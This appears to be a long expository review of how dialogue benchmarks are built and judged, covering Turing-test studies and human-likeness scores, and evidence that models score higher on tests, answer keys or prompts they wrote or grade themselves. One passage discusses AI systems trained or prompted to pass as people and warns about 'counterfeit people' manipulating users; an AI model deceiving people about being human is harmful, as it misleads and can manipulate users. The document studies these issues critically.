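The persona lowered people's accuracy from 68.53 to 39.85 percent and Claude's from 95.80 to 59.04 percent, but had little effect on GPTZero's. The better judges were newer than the models they identified, so they may have seen similar output in training. GPTZero was only 59.02 percent accurate on ELIZA, while Claude recognised it every time. GPTZero seems to detect statistical patterns typical of language models rather than inhuman conversation in general.

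A difference that people don't notice may not matter if the goal is a companion that feels human, but it matters if researchers want to use generated dialogues in place of human ones, because a candidate system could learn or exploit it.

All of these tests used text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test for spoken conversation, people correctly identified about 84 percent of the dialogues between a person and a machine. A system that passes a written test may therefore still fail a spoken one.

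### Turning human-likeness into a list of traits

A Turing test can show that a system seems human without explaining why. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, used the same 557 games to look for the reasons. Their method has three steps:

1. GPT-5 guesses which partner in each game is human and gives three to five reasons. Grouping the 2,735 reasons and merging duplicates leaves 32 traits, such as brief and casual replies, small typos, admitting ignorance and occasional impatience.
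2. GPT-5 rates every conversation from 1 to 5 on each trait.
3. A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, learns how much each rating should count.

With all 32 traits, the method classified 77.47 percent of the conversations correctly as human or AI. With the 16 most heavily weighted traits, it managed 77.12 percent. The score for a conversation is

b + w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w₁₆A₁₆

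where each A is a rating, each w is its weight and b is a constant. The weight for brief, casual replies is 1.37, the largest by far. Raising that rating from 2 to 5 adds about 4.1 to the score, which multiplies the estimated odds that the speaker is human by about 60. Typos and informal grammar have a weight of 0.71, and lowercase texting has 0.47.

Surprisingly, natural, idiomatic phrasing (weight −0.73) and good follow-up questions (−0.43) both count as signs of a machine. This may be because the persona prompt told the AI systems to use slang and ask questions back. The weights describe how people differed from these particular systems in five-minute chats, and Hasan and colleagues warn against treating the weights as a universal measure.

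The score did transfer to one other setting, conversations about cancer care, where a randomly chosen human patient outscored a randomly chosen AI patient about 91 percent of the time. But the AI was GPT-3.5, so this was probably an easy comparison.

Hasan and colleagues then used the score to train models. In a blind comparison, 69 participants played doctors and chatted with two simulated patients at a time. The trained version of Qwen2.5-14B had a win rate of 61.78 percent for seeming more human, compared with 53.62 percent for the original and 34.29 percent for GPT-4o mini. Yet GPT-4o mini beat the trained Qwen model on two tests of emotional intelligence: both parts of EmoBench, and EQ-Bench 3, where it scored 61.35 against Qwen's 52.25.

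This is some of the clearest evidence that understanding emotions and sounding human are separate abilities. If DialogBench's emotion and personality tasks also measure something separate from sounding human, a high score on them would be weak evidence that people would take the system for a person.

### Matching the spread of human answers

*HLB*, the Human-Likeness Benchmark (Duan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), repeats ten experiments from the psychology of language and compares the models' answers with those of 1,905 people. It doesn't use an answer key or ask people to judge the answers. One experiment asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer without noticing that the question should say Noah, so a model that always notices is less human-like. Another tests whether people link spiky-sounding invented words with spiky shapes.

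For each question, P is the distribution of human answers, Q is the distribution of the model's answers and M is the average of the two. The score is

1 − ½[KL(P‖M) + KL(Q‖M)]

where KL measures how far one distribution is from another. Identical distributions score 1.

Suppose 80 percent of people give answer A and 20 percent give answer B. With base-2 logarithms, a model that always answers A scores about 0.89, while one that answers A 80 percent of the time scores 1. A test like DialogBench that counted A as correct would reverse the order, giving the first model 100 percent and the second 80 percent.

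Models can also show a human tendency much more strongly than people do. The word "post" can mean mail or a job. After a sentence that used "post" to mean a job, 20 percent of people later understood the word that way, compared with 18 percent after a sentence that used "job" instead. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 52 and 38 percent.

Better models weren't reliably more human-like by this measure. GPT-4o scored 58.58 out of 100 and GPT-3.5 scored 58.32, a difference that was not statistically significant. The first version of Mistral's small chat model scored 62.77, while the third scored 52.45. The experiments use isolated sentences and short passages, so they measure how a model uses language, not how it behaves in a conversation.

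### The same systems under different tests

The three kinds of test have few models in common, but the overlap is enough to show how much they disagree:

| System | DialogBench, English | Human-Likeness Benchmark | Turing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.06 | – | 54% (2024) |
| GPT-3.5 / ChatGPT | 78.08 | 58.32 | 20% (2023) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 64.40 | 50.18 | – |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 60.32 | 57.47 | – |
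| GPT-4o, no persona | – | 58.58 | 21% (2025) |

ChatGPT is almost 18 points ahead of Llama-2-7B-Chat on DialogBench, but the two nearly tie on the Human-Likeness Benchmark. Mistral is ahead of Llama on DialogBench but behind it on the Human-Likeness Benchmark. Small gaps mean little, because the exact versions of ChatGPT may differ and the Turing tests used different rules, but these disagreements are too large to dismiss as noise. The measures don't always conflict, since GPT-4 leads GPT-3.5 on both DialogBench and the Turing test.

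A single definition can also give opposite results if the human comparison group changes. *Deep Persona* (Dror, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2026) measures how close a system's conversations are to human ones in fluency, attention to new topics and emotional expression. A model's replies to people seeking mental health advice scored 0.79 out of 1 for naturalness when compared with experts' answers to the same people, but the same replies scored only 0.05 when compared with everyday small talk. A builder who claims that a system is human-like therefore needs to say which people it resembles and in what situation.

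### Is human-likeness a good goal?

Ou and colleagues argue that human-likeness matters because it helps people form lasting connections with a system. DialogBench doesn't test this, since people would have to talk to the candidates for weeks, and in DialogBench nobody talks to them. Hasan and colleagues make a more practical case. Medical students, for example, can practise difficult conversations with a simulated patient, but the practice is less useful if the patient talks like an assistant. The same reasoning applies to the simulated users in a benchmark.

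The case is weaker for ordinary assistants. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) measures human-like tone with GPT-2, a small language model. A text has a human-like tone if GPT-2 gives "he said" or "she said" a higher probability than "it said" as the text's introduction. For example, "Hello!" gets a positive score and computer code gets a negative one.

They applied the measure to more than 400,000 examples, mostly from datasets in which people had chosen between two replies. The preferred replies were slightly less human-like on average, and the largest difference in any dataset was about 4 percent. For greetings, however, the preferred replies were about 3 percent more human-like.

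These averages don't show that tone caused the preference, because in some of the examples the more human-like reply came from a weaker model and didn't answer the question. Cheng and colleagues ran a better test by training a Llama model to use a less human-like tone and comparing it with the original. People preferred the new version's reply for 40 percent of the prompts and the original's for 36 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. This evidence suggests that most users don't need a human-like tone, but not that they strongly dislike it. Those who preferred the new version said that it was more concise and didn't pretend to have feelings, while others liked the original because it was friendly.

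This definition of human-likeness also conflicts with the one in *HAL*. Cheng and colleagues consider the tone of "No problem, I can help you with that!" relatively human-like because a person is more likely than a thing to say it. But when Hasan and colleagues asked participants how they had recognised the less human chatbot, 17 of 55 mentioned overly polite or formal replies. Removing an assistant's pleasantries could therefore make it more human-like by one measure and less so by the other.

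The more serious objection is that people may trust a human-like system too much, become emotionally dependent on it or tell it private things. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research on these harms but don't measure them. They find that a human-like tone correlates with language that suggests social closeness (0.87) and low status (0.80). The closeness could encourage dependence. A human-like tone also correlates with feminine language, and they argue that the combination of feminine language and low status reinforces stereotypes.

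Deception is another risk, and the evidence for it is more direct. Jones and Bergen showed that people can mistake a suitably prompted model for a person, and they warn that such "counterfeit people" could manipulate users or devalue real relationships. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that others could use their method to train models to impersonate people, and that they can't prevent this.

Most of DialogBench's tasks would still be useful if human-likeness were not the goal. An assistant should notice when a user is upset, remember details from the conversation and avoid contradicting itself, and it can do all this while making clear that it is a machine. Calling the result a score for understanding dialogue would describe the test better and avoid rewarding developers for making their systems pass as people.

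## Does a model score higher on a test whose questions and answers it wrote?

On average, a model does score higher on a test it wrote, at least when it also decides which answers are correct. In *SILENCER*, Yuan and colleagues had seven language models write tests, and each model then took all of them. On average, a model's score relative to the others was higher on its own test than on human-made tests. Most of this advantage seemed to come from mistakes in the answer key, which the model repeated when it took the test. In several later experiments, the answers came from documents or were checked by running code, and models had little or no advantage on their own tests.

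### Measuring the advantage

A model's raw scores on two tests are hard to compare, because one test may simply be easier. Yuan and colleagues therefore use relative performance, which is a model's accuracy divided by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. Self-bias is then

relative performance on the model's own test − relative performance on a human-made test

Suppose a model scores 80 percent on a test it wrote, where the reference models average 64 percent, and 69 percent on a human-made test, where they average 60 percent. Its self-bias is 0.80/0.64 − 0.69/0.60 = 1.25 − 1.15 = 0.10. The model's raw scores differ by 11 points, but part of that gap is because its own test was easier for the reference models too. On a test where the reference models average 60 percent, a self-bias of 0.10 equals 6 points.

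The seven generators were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B. They used BenchMaker, the method in which a generator checks its own questions and answer keys as it writes. The human-made benchmarks were MATH for mathematics and MMLU-Pro for language understanding. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

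Individual models varied, and some did worse on most of the generated tests than on the human-made ones. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to contamination. A model trained on MATH gets an inflated score on it, which makes its self-bias look too small. The inflated score also raises the group average, which makes the other models' self-bias look too large. The statistical check ConStat flagged two of the seven models on MATH and four on MMLU-Pro. But ConStat predicts a model's score on the human-made test from its results on synthetic ones, so a model that is bad at generated questions could look contaminated even if it isn't.

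However, contamination can't explain the two averages, because the same seven models were both the candidates and the reference group. Their relative performances on any single test must therefore average exactly 1, so the human-made test contributes 1 to the average self-bias, whichever models had seen it. An average self-bias of 0.103 means that the models' relative performance on their own mathematics tests averaged 1.103.

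### Where the advantage comes from

A model might write questions about subjects it knows well, phrase them in a way it finds easy to follow, or put mistakes in the key that it later repeats. To estimate each effect, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time:

| Source tested | Questions | Answer key | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | Human-made | The model's own answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |
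| Question domain | The model's, reworded by o3-mini | o3-mini's answers | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Language style | Human-made, reworded by the model | Human-made | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| All three together | The model's | The model's | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Wrong keys make up 67 percent of the sum of the three estimates in mathematics and 80 percent in language understanding. These shares are approximate because the three estimates add up to more than the total (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics). The wrong-key estimate may also be too high because it relies on the model's answers to human-written questions, and a model could easily make more mistakes on those than in the keys to its own questions.

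The domain estimate depends on OpenAI's o3-mini, which was used instead of human annotators because annotating so many tests by hand was impractical. The estimate treats o3-mini's answers as correct even when they are wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, also from OpenAI, may share more of o3-mini's mistakes than the other models do.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) also finds self-bias on open prompts. These have no answer key, so wrong keys can't be the only cause of self-bias in general.

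### How a model gains from its own mistakes

Suppose a generator writes 100 items and gets 12 of the keys wrong. That is close to the error rate of 12.3 percent that o3-mini found in the generated mathematics tests. The generator and an unrelated rival then take the test:

| | Generator | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 88 items with a right key | 80 | 80 |
| On the 12 items with a wrong key: same mistake as the key | 9 | 2 |
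| Right answer, marked wrong | 3 | 6 |
| Some other wrong answer | 0 | 4 |
| Score on the test | 89 | 82 |
| Questions really answered correctly | 83 | 86 |

The rival model answers three more questions correctly than the generator but scores seven points lower. This can happen even if the generator hasn't memorized the test. If it misreads a question the same way when writing the answer key and when taking the test, its wrong answer matches the key and is marked correct.

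Yuan and colleagues also prove a general version. If a model gives answer y to a question with probability p(y), and it both writes the key and takes the test, its two answers match with probability Σ p(y)². If a model with probabilities q(y) writes the key instead, the chance of a match is Σ p(y)q(y). Now compare a group of T models that each use their own key with the same models using keys from randomly chosen members of the group. On average, the models match their own keys more often, by

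(1/2T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y [pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y)]²

This is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if all the models have the same probabilities.

If one model picks option A on a two-option question 90 percent of the time and another picks it 60 percent of the time, they match their own answer keys 82 and 52 percent of the time, an average of 67 percent. When the key comes from one of the two models at random, the average is 62.5 percent. But the second model matches the first model's key 58 percent of the time, more often than it matches its own. The proof therefore applies only to the group average, and an inconsistent model may gain nothing from writing its own key.

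A generator's mistakes can also raise other models' scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would pick the same one a third of the time. The models studied agreed much more often, and two closely related Llama models agreed 97 percent of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. A strong generator's mistakes are therefore likely to raise the scores of related models, and perhaps those of other strong models.

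### Repairing individual items

Yuan and colleagues propose a remedy for each of the three sources:

- To broaden the subjects, every generator suggests attributes for the questions, such as topics or the number of reasoning steps. Each generator then merges all the suggestions into the list it will use.
- To vary the style, a randomly chosen generator rewords each question without changing its meaning.
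- To correct the keys, all the generators answer each question and give their reasons. The model that wrote the item reads their responses and decides on the final key. Yuan and colleagues call this label calibration.

They tested these remedies on mathematics, language understanding and commonsense reasoning. The human-made benchmark for commonsense reasoning was HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. They averaged the results over 1,000 random selections of generators and reference models from a pool of 16, so the starting values differ from those above. The last column shows the average Pearson correlation with the three human-made benchmarks.

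| Version of the test | Self-bias, mathematics | Self-bias, language | Self-bias, commonsense | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker alone | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.705 |
| With shared attributes | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.106 | 0.712 |
| With rewording | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.111 | 0.710 |
| With label calibration | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 | 0.731 |
| With all three | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 | 0.738 |
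| All three, equal mix of generators | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.833 |
| All three, weighted mix of generators | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.863 |

The three item-level remedies together removed only 15 to 36 percent of the self-bias. If wrong keys cause most of that bias, label calibration should have removed far more of it. In mathematics it removed 8 percent, less than rewording did. One likely reason is that it corrected few keys. According to o3-mini, the share of correct keys in mathematics rose only from 87.7 to 89.2 percent, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash it fell slightly. Label calibration also leaves the final choice of key to the model that made the mistake.

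Asking more models may not help much, because they often make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but the others often outvoted it. Label calibration could do better because it compares reasons instead of counting votes, but a shared mistake would still look like a consensus.

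### Mixing several generators

Most of the improvement came from combining the generators' tests. Suppose four equally good models each gain 8 points on the items they wrote. In an equal mix, each has written a quarter of the items, so each gains 2 points overall and the four tie. A fifth model that is just as good but wrote none of the items would finish 2 points behind them. Mixing therefore makes comparisons between the generators fairer, but models that wrote no items remain at a disadvantage, which shrinks as the number of generators grows.

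*SILENCER* also gives some generators more weight than others:

1. It starts with equal weights and calculates each model's weighted average performance over all the tests.
2. It measures how closely the results of each generator's test correlate with those averages.
3. It makes the new weights proportional to the correlations, counting negative ones as almost zero, and repeats the process until the weights settle.

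For example, if three tests have correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, they supply 45, 40 and 15 percent of the items in the next round. The procedure needs no human-made test, which is useful because builders often generate a benchmark when no suitable one exists. Yuan and colleagues also tried basing the weights on each generator's accuracy or on a direct estimate of its self-bias, but those weights tracked the true self-bias less closely.

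The procedure's weakness is that it treats agreement as a sign of quality. Three of the seven generators are Qwen models or descend from one, and two others are versions of GPT-4o. If related generators agree because they share mistakes, the procedure gives their tests more weight and gives less to a sound test that disagrees with them.

Across the three tasks and two methods of writing items, BenchMaker and AttrPrompt, the full procedure reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. The average correlation with human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833, although such agreement is only partial evidence that a test is valid. The procedure used about 30 percent more tokens, which adds only modestly to the cost because generated items are cheap.

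In a further experiment, self-bias fell from 0.030 with three generators to 0.005 with seven. With only three, weighting made little difference, as an equal mix had a self-bias of 0.031. Adding items makes a score more precise, but it didn't reduce the self-bias of an equal mix, which stayed at 0.021 when the number of items per subtask rose from 50 to 200.

### Later tests with answers from outside the generator

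Several later experiments had different models write versions of the same test, though without comparing them with a matching human-made one. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, had three leading models each write 65 questions based on recent mathematics papers. Four models then answered all of them, with these scores in percent:

| Candidate | GPT-6.1 Sol's questions | Opus 5.5's questions | Gemini 4 Argon's questions |
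|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.1 | 90.0 | 89.2 |
| Opus 5.5 | 83.9 | 82.3 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.2 | 72.3 | 51.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 58.5 | 60.8 | 47.7 |

The models rank in the same order on all three sets, and Gemini did worst on its own questions. Gemini's questions were harder for everyone, but dividing each score by the average of the four candidates still shows no advantage. Gemini's relative score was 0.80 on its own set and 0.98 and 0.95 on the others, while Opus scored between 1.08 and 1.09 on all three. With 65 questions per set, a small self-bias could have gone unnoticed. Nobody reviewed these questions by hand, and Gemini ran at medium effort because it kept failing at high effort.

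*RAGalyst* (2025) reports a similar result with weaker models. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-30B each wrote 500 questions from military documents, then answered all three sets using retrieved passages. Only Qwen got its highest correctness score on its own set. After the same adjustment for difficulty, each model's score on its own questions was within 0.01 of its average on the other two sets.

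*DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari et al., 2026) tested whether models score higher on tasks written by a model from their own family. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote about 600 programming tasks, which were used to test nine newer models. In a regression that controlled for the model tested, the generator's family, programming language, task type and answer length, models did not score significantly higher on tasks from their own family. The models' rankings on the three sets of tasks were similar, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.91.

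In all three experiments, something outside the generator constrained the answers. The mathematics answers came from the source papers, the military answers came from documents, and hidden tests determined whether the code worked. The results are therefore consistent with wrong answer keys being the main source of self-bias, but they don't prove it, because the experiments also differ from *SILENCER* in their models and subjects.

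Some builders now design their tests with this risk in mind. *MentalBench* (2026) takes its right answers and wrong options from diagnostic rules that a psychiatrist helped build, and three language models write only the patients' stories. *SOMA* (2026), a test of video understanding, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate questions and also tests it, but Gemini only fills in question templates. The answers and wrong options come from existing annotations. The builders also remove any question that Gemini and at least one other model can answer without watching the video. This removes some questions Gemini would have got right, whereas a filter that keeps the questions a model answers correctly raises that model's score.

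### What may carry over to dialogue

*SILENCER* included no dialogue tasks. The closest was HellaSwag, because choosing a plausible continuation resembles choosing the next reply. Self-bias on HellaSwag was about as large as in mathematics, and the item-level remedies helped least there.

The most direct evidence on dialogue comes from *RankJudge*, where a candidate model reads two conversations, chooses the better one, and identifies the flawed turn and the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the first set of items, and it ranked second of 21 candidates. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a second set from the same kinds of documents, GPT-5.5 dropped to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 models kept nearly the same order (Spearman correlation 0.979), and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. The second set had only 107 usable pairs, versus 652 in the first, so the exact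 ranks are uncertain.

*RankJudge* describes this as self-preference. But the same model wrote both conversations in each pair, so a general preference for its own style wouldn't help it choose between them. A model may more easily recognise the kind of flaw it would plant itself. The builders had decided which conversation would be better and what type of flaw to plant before the conversations were generated. So deciding the answer in advance doesn't guarantee a fair test if the model still has to turn that answer into a dialogue.

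Instruction-tuned models averaged about 62 percent on the English version of DialogBench, so the self-bias of 0.058 to 0.103 reported in *SILENCER* would have added roughly 4 to 6 points to GPT-4's score. GPT-4 led ChatGPT by 8 points. Without self-bias, it would probably still have come first, but by only 2 to 4 points. The lead would shrink less if ChatGPT, a related model, also benefited from GPT-4's answer keys. Self-bias in maths and general knowledge may be a poor guide to self-bias in dialogue.

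The human check on DialogBench suggests that GPT-4 gains at most about 7.5 points from wrong answer keys. It would gain that much if every English key that a majority of the experts contradicted were wrong, and if GPT-4 repeated all those mistakes while its rivals repeated none, so the real gain is surely smaller.

A dialogue answer key can also favour the model that wrote it without being wrong. In a personality item, for example, the key records which of four plausible replies GPT-4 chose as the best fit. The proof above depends only on how often two answers match, so it applies to preferences as well as to mistakes. Label calibration would replace one model's preferences with a compromise among several models. It would be better to have people choose the answers for these items.

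Rewording is riskier in dialogue than in mathematics. If a second model turns "Fine, do what you want" into "Of course, whatever you prefer", the speaker no longer sounds annoyed, and the answer key for an emotion question may become wrong. Using several models to write the items should transfer to dialogue more easily, if the models come from different families and write reliable answer keys. The benchmark's builders could then report a separate score for each generator's items, so that readers can see whether a model does unusually well on the items it wrote.

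## Does the advantage remain when the model writes only the prompts?

Yuan and colleagues identified three sources of self-bias, the largest being that a model gains by repeating its own mistakes in the answer key. An open prompt has no answer key, so this source is absent, but the prompt's subject and wording may still suit the model that wrote it. Xu and colleagues tested this mainly with translation. Three leading models of 2025 did somewhat better on texts they had written themselves, at least in languages they write poorly, and the advantage grew when the same model also graded the replies. On English chatbot prompts, two of the three had almost no advantage even when they both wrote the prompts and graded the replies.

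### Bias measured in ranks

The three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote 200 texts for each of six translation directions, and all three then translated every text. Four directions were into English, from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, and two were from English, into Bemba and Aymara. Xu and colleagues chose languages with relatively little training data because the models' translations differ more in quality in those languages. They adapted their instructions from the templates of Pombal and colleagues, which vary the topic and style at random.

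In this experiment, each prompt was a text to translate and each reply was its translation. In one version, the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations from 1 to 6. In another, MetricX-QE graded them, a separate program that estimates translation quality without a reference translation.

Some tests are harder than others and some judges are more generous, so the grades for each text became ranks, with 1 as the best. A model's self-bias is then

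average rank on its own test − average of its ranks on the other two models' tests

A lower rank number is better, so a negative result means that the model did better on its own test. These are the average ranks for the four directions into English when the generator also graded:

| Test written and graded by | Gemini's rank | GPT's rank | Claude's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.525 | 1.564 |
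| GPT | 1.509 | 1.222 | 1.782 |
| Claude | 1.457 | 1.506 | 1.123 |

Each row adds up to less than 6 because models with equal grades share the better rank. Gemini's self-bias is 1.222 − (1.509 + 1.457)/2 = −0.261, and the same calculation gives −0.294 for GPT and −0.550 for Claude. Every model came first on its own test. Someone who had only Claude's test would conclude that Claude was the best translator of the three, although it came last on both of the other tests.

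### Writing the prompts and grading the replies

Replacing the judge with MetricX-QE shows how much of the bias comes from the prompts alone:

| Setting | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes the texts, MetricX-QE grades | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| The model writes the texts and grades | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

With the outside grader, all three models still did slightly better on their own texts. A model would get a bias of −0.124 by moving up one place on one text in eight. When the generator also graded, the bias was significantly larger for all three. The increase was small for GPT, while Claude's bias became about six times as large.

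Google developed both MetricX-QE and Gemini, and most of the paper's authors work there. This probably matters little, because a general bias in MetricX-QE toward Gemini's translations would improve Gemini's rank on all three tests, and the subtraction would cancel most of that effect.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two sources of bias compound each other. Their results show that self-grading makes the bias worse, but the two effects don't simply add together. Gemini and GPT favoured themselves even more when grading translations of human-written texts than when grading translations of texts they had written. This comparison is loose because the two sets of texts differ in other ways.

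A judge can also favour its own work without recognising it as its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a model has failed a question, it may choose its own reply because it judges such questions badly, whoever wrote the replies. A model that misreads a Bemba sentence when translating it will probably misread it again when grading. This resembles how a generator repeats a mistake in its answer key, and it should happen most often in the languages the model knows least.

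### Why a model might do better on its own prompts

One possible cause of the advantage is that the original template asks the model for a reference translation along with each text, which may lead it to choose texts it can translate. When Xu and colleagues asked for the text alone, translations of Gemini's Bemba texts became much worse, with their MetricX-QE score, where lower is better, rising from 2.73 to 8.49. The scores rose much less for GPT (4.76 to 5.33) and Claude (3.89 to 4.07). A chat template that asks for a reference answer along with the prompt could similarly lead the model to choose prompts it can answer.

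Leaving out the reference translation didn't remove the bias. For Bemba, when the generator also graded, Gemini's bias shrank from −0.591 to −0.515, but GPT's grew from −0.202 to −0.253 and Claude's from −0.617 to −0.763.

The paper's main explanation is that each model falls back on its own stock patterns in a language it doesn't know well. It then translates these familiar patterns more accurately than its rivals do, and may reward them when it grades. To look for such patterns, Xu and colleagues used chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each text, they averaged the scores of the five most similar texts by the same model, all on other topics. They then did the same with the texts of each other model:

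| Texts by | Bemba, same model | Bemba, other two models | English, same model | English, other two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 35.8 | 32.7 and 32.0 | 36.1 | 35.8 and 34.1 |
| GPT | 37.8 | 32.3 and 31.6 | 34.9 | 33.0 and 31.5 |
| Claude | 38.6 | 36.4 and 36.0 | 36.9 | 36.8 and 36.5 |

In Bemba, each model's texts were more similar to each other than to the other models' texts. In English, this difference almost disappeared for Gemini and Claude but not for GPT. The difference in Bemba was largest for GPT and smallest for Claude, and the biases from the prompts alone followed the same order. Three models are too few to establish a connection, but the explanation predicts this pattern.

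In Bemba and Aymara, the models also differed in the share of distinct words in a text, by 0.66 to 1.49 standard deviations between each pair, and all three used a less varied vocabulary than human writers. In English, GPT was within 0.2 standard deviations of both other models.

Some texts broke down into repetition. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeats the word "lurawinak" more than 50 times, and Gemini's own translation renders this as "various other activities". If a text with ten or more repeated four-word sequences counts as broken, 22.3 percent of Gemini's texts were broken, compared with 5.8 percent of GPT's and none of Claude's.

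Xu and colleagues suggest that a model handles its own broken texts better than other models do, but the effect looks small. Judging from their percentages, Gemini's translations removed the repetition from 12 of Gemini's 89 broken texts, while GPT's removed it from 8 and Claude's from 5. GPT had no such advantage on its own 23 broken texts.

Shared characters are also a crude measure of style, so a model may have a recognisable style in English even if the gap there is small. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) used LUAR, a measure designed to recognise authors. Similarity averaged 0.92 between texts by Qwen and 0.84 between texts by GLM-4, but 0.75 between a Qwen text and a GLM-4 text, even though the task was to imitate real people's writing.

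### Choosing the most varied prompts

If repetition causes the bias, more varied prompts should reduce it. Xu and colleagues took three sets of 50 texts from each model's 200: those most similar to the model's other texts, those least similar, and a random selection. With the generator also grading, the average bias for Bemba and Aymara was:

| Texts | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 most repetitive | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
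| 50 at random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| 50 most varied | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

The most varied texts produced significantly less bias than the most repetitive ones for Gemini and Claude, but not for GPT. The random set is a more useful comparison for a benchmark builder because it shows the bias without any filter. Choosing varied texts instead of random ones reduced Gemini's bias by about a quarter and Claude's by less than 3 percent, while GPT's rose slightly.

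Gemini may have benefited the most only because it wrote the most broken texts. Claude wrote no broken texts and had the most varied vocabulary of the three, yet its bias was the largest in every set. Repetition therefore can't be the main reason for Claude's bias. Most of that bias appears only when Claude grades the translations.

### The effect of the language

Bias was much smaller when the models wrote in English. When the model that generated the test also graded it, the bias for English into Bemba was −0.145 for Gemini, 0.103 for GPT and 0.138 for Claude, so GPT and Claude ranked slightly worse on their own tests. Gemini's bias was also close to zero (0.005) for Kurdish into English, perhaps because there is more training data for Kurdish than for the other three languages. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend generating test material in languages that the models handle well.

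The bias from the prompts alone was also smaller in English, at 0.024 for Gemini and 0.054 for GPT. Claude's bias was −0.076 in English, close to its −0.093 in the other languages.

Reversing the direction changes the language of both the prompt and the replies, though, so the replies are in Bemba instead of English. The models also favoured their own translations less in that direction when the source texts were written by humans, and the models' writing habits can't have affected those texts. The models may just be worse at recognising their own style in Bemba.

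A small measured bias can also mean that the test was too easy to reveal a larger one. On Chinese texts, each model again gave itself the highest average grade, but by tiny margins. On Gemini's test, all three models scored between 5.998 and 6.000 out of 6, which leaves almost no room for an advantage.

### Chatbot prompts

In the experiment closest to dialogue, each model used a similar template to write prompts in the style of Chatbot Arena. All three models answered the prompts, and the model that wrote them graded the answers for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clarity.

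Self-bias was again large in Bemba and Aymara. In English, it was −0.018 for Gemini, 0.005 for Claude and −0.205 for GPT. Xu and colleagues summarise the English results as near zero, but GPT's bias was about as large as it was on translation from Bemba.

GPT may have had a real advantage, since its English texts in the translation experiment were the most distinctive of the three. But extra ties could also explain some or all of the −0.205. A judge that gives many equal grades improves every model's average rank, and all three models ranked better on GPT's English test than on the other two tests.

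This experiment doesn't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the grading, so we can't tell from it how much English chat prompts alone favour the model that wrote them. Each conversation is also only one message and one reply. Some of the prompts are odd, such as the English example "what unseen current shapes the City's final line?", which isn't how most people talk to a chatbot.

In the newer results from *RankJudge*, both generators ranked higher on their own English dialogues, which is a reason for caution. However, the generator also wrote the assistant's replies in those dialogues, including the flawed one, so the advantage may not come from the user's messages at all.

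### Ranking other models

A generator that favours itself may still rank other models fairly. For Bemba into English, Xu and colleagues had each of the three leading models write and grade a test for three weaker open models, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Large and Qwen3 32B. All three tests ranked Gemma first, Mistral second and Qwen third. The average ranks of Gemma and Mistral each varied by no more than about 0.05 across the tests. GPT's test ranked Qwen about a quarter of a place worse than the other two did, but the order stayed the same because the gaps between the open models were around half a place or more. Gemini's test showed no sign of favouring Gemma, although Google makes both.

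Pombal and colleagues also found that one model can both write the prompts and grade the answers and still produce a useful ranking. Of the 49 combinations of generator and judge they tried for English chat prompts, the one that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for both agreed best with Chatbot Arena's ranking. But agreement can be close even when the model has a large bias toward itself. With 22 candidates there are 231 pairs, so ranking one model five places too high reverses the order of only five pairs, or about 2 percent.

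### Three models and no human ranking

The bias figures compare a model's rank on its own test with its ranks on its peers' tests, which are also biased. When GPT's test raises GPT's rank, Gemini and Claude rank lower on it, so their ranks on their own tests look better by comparison.

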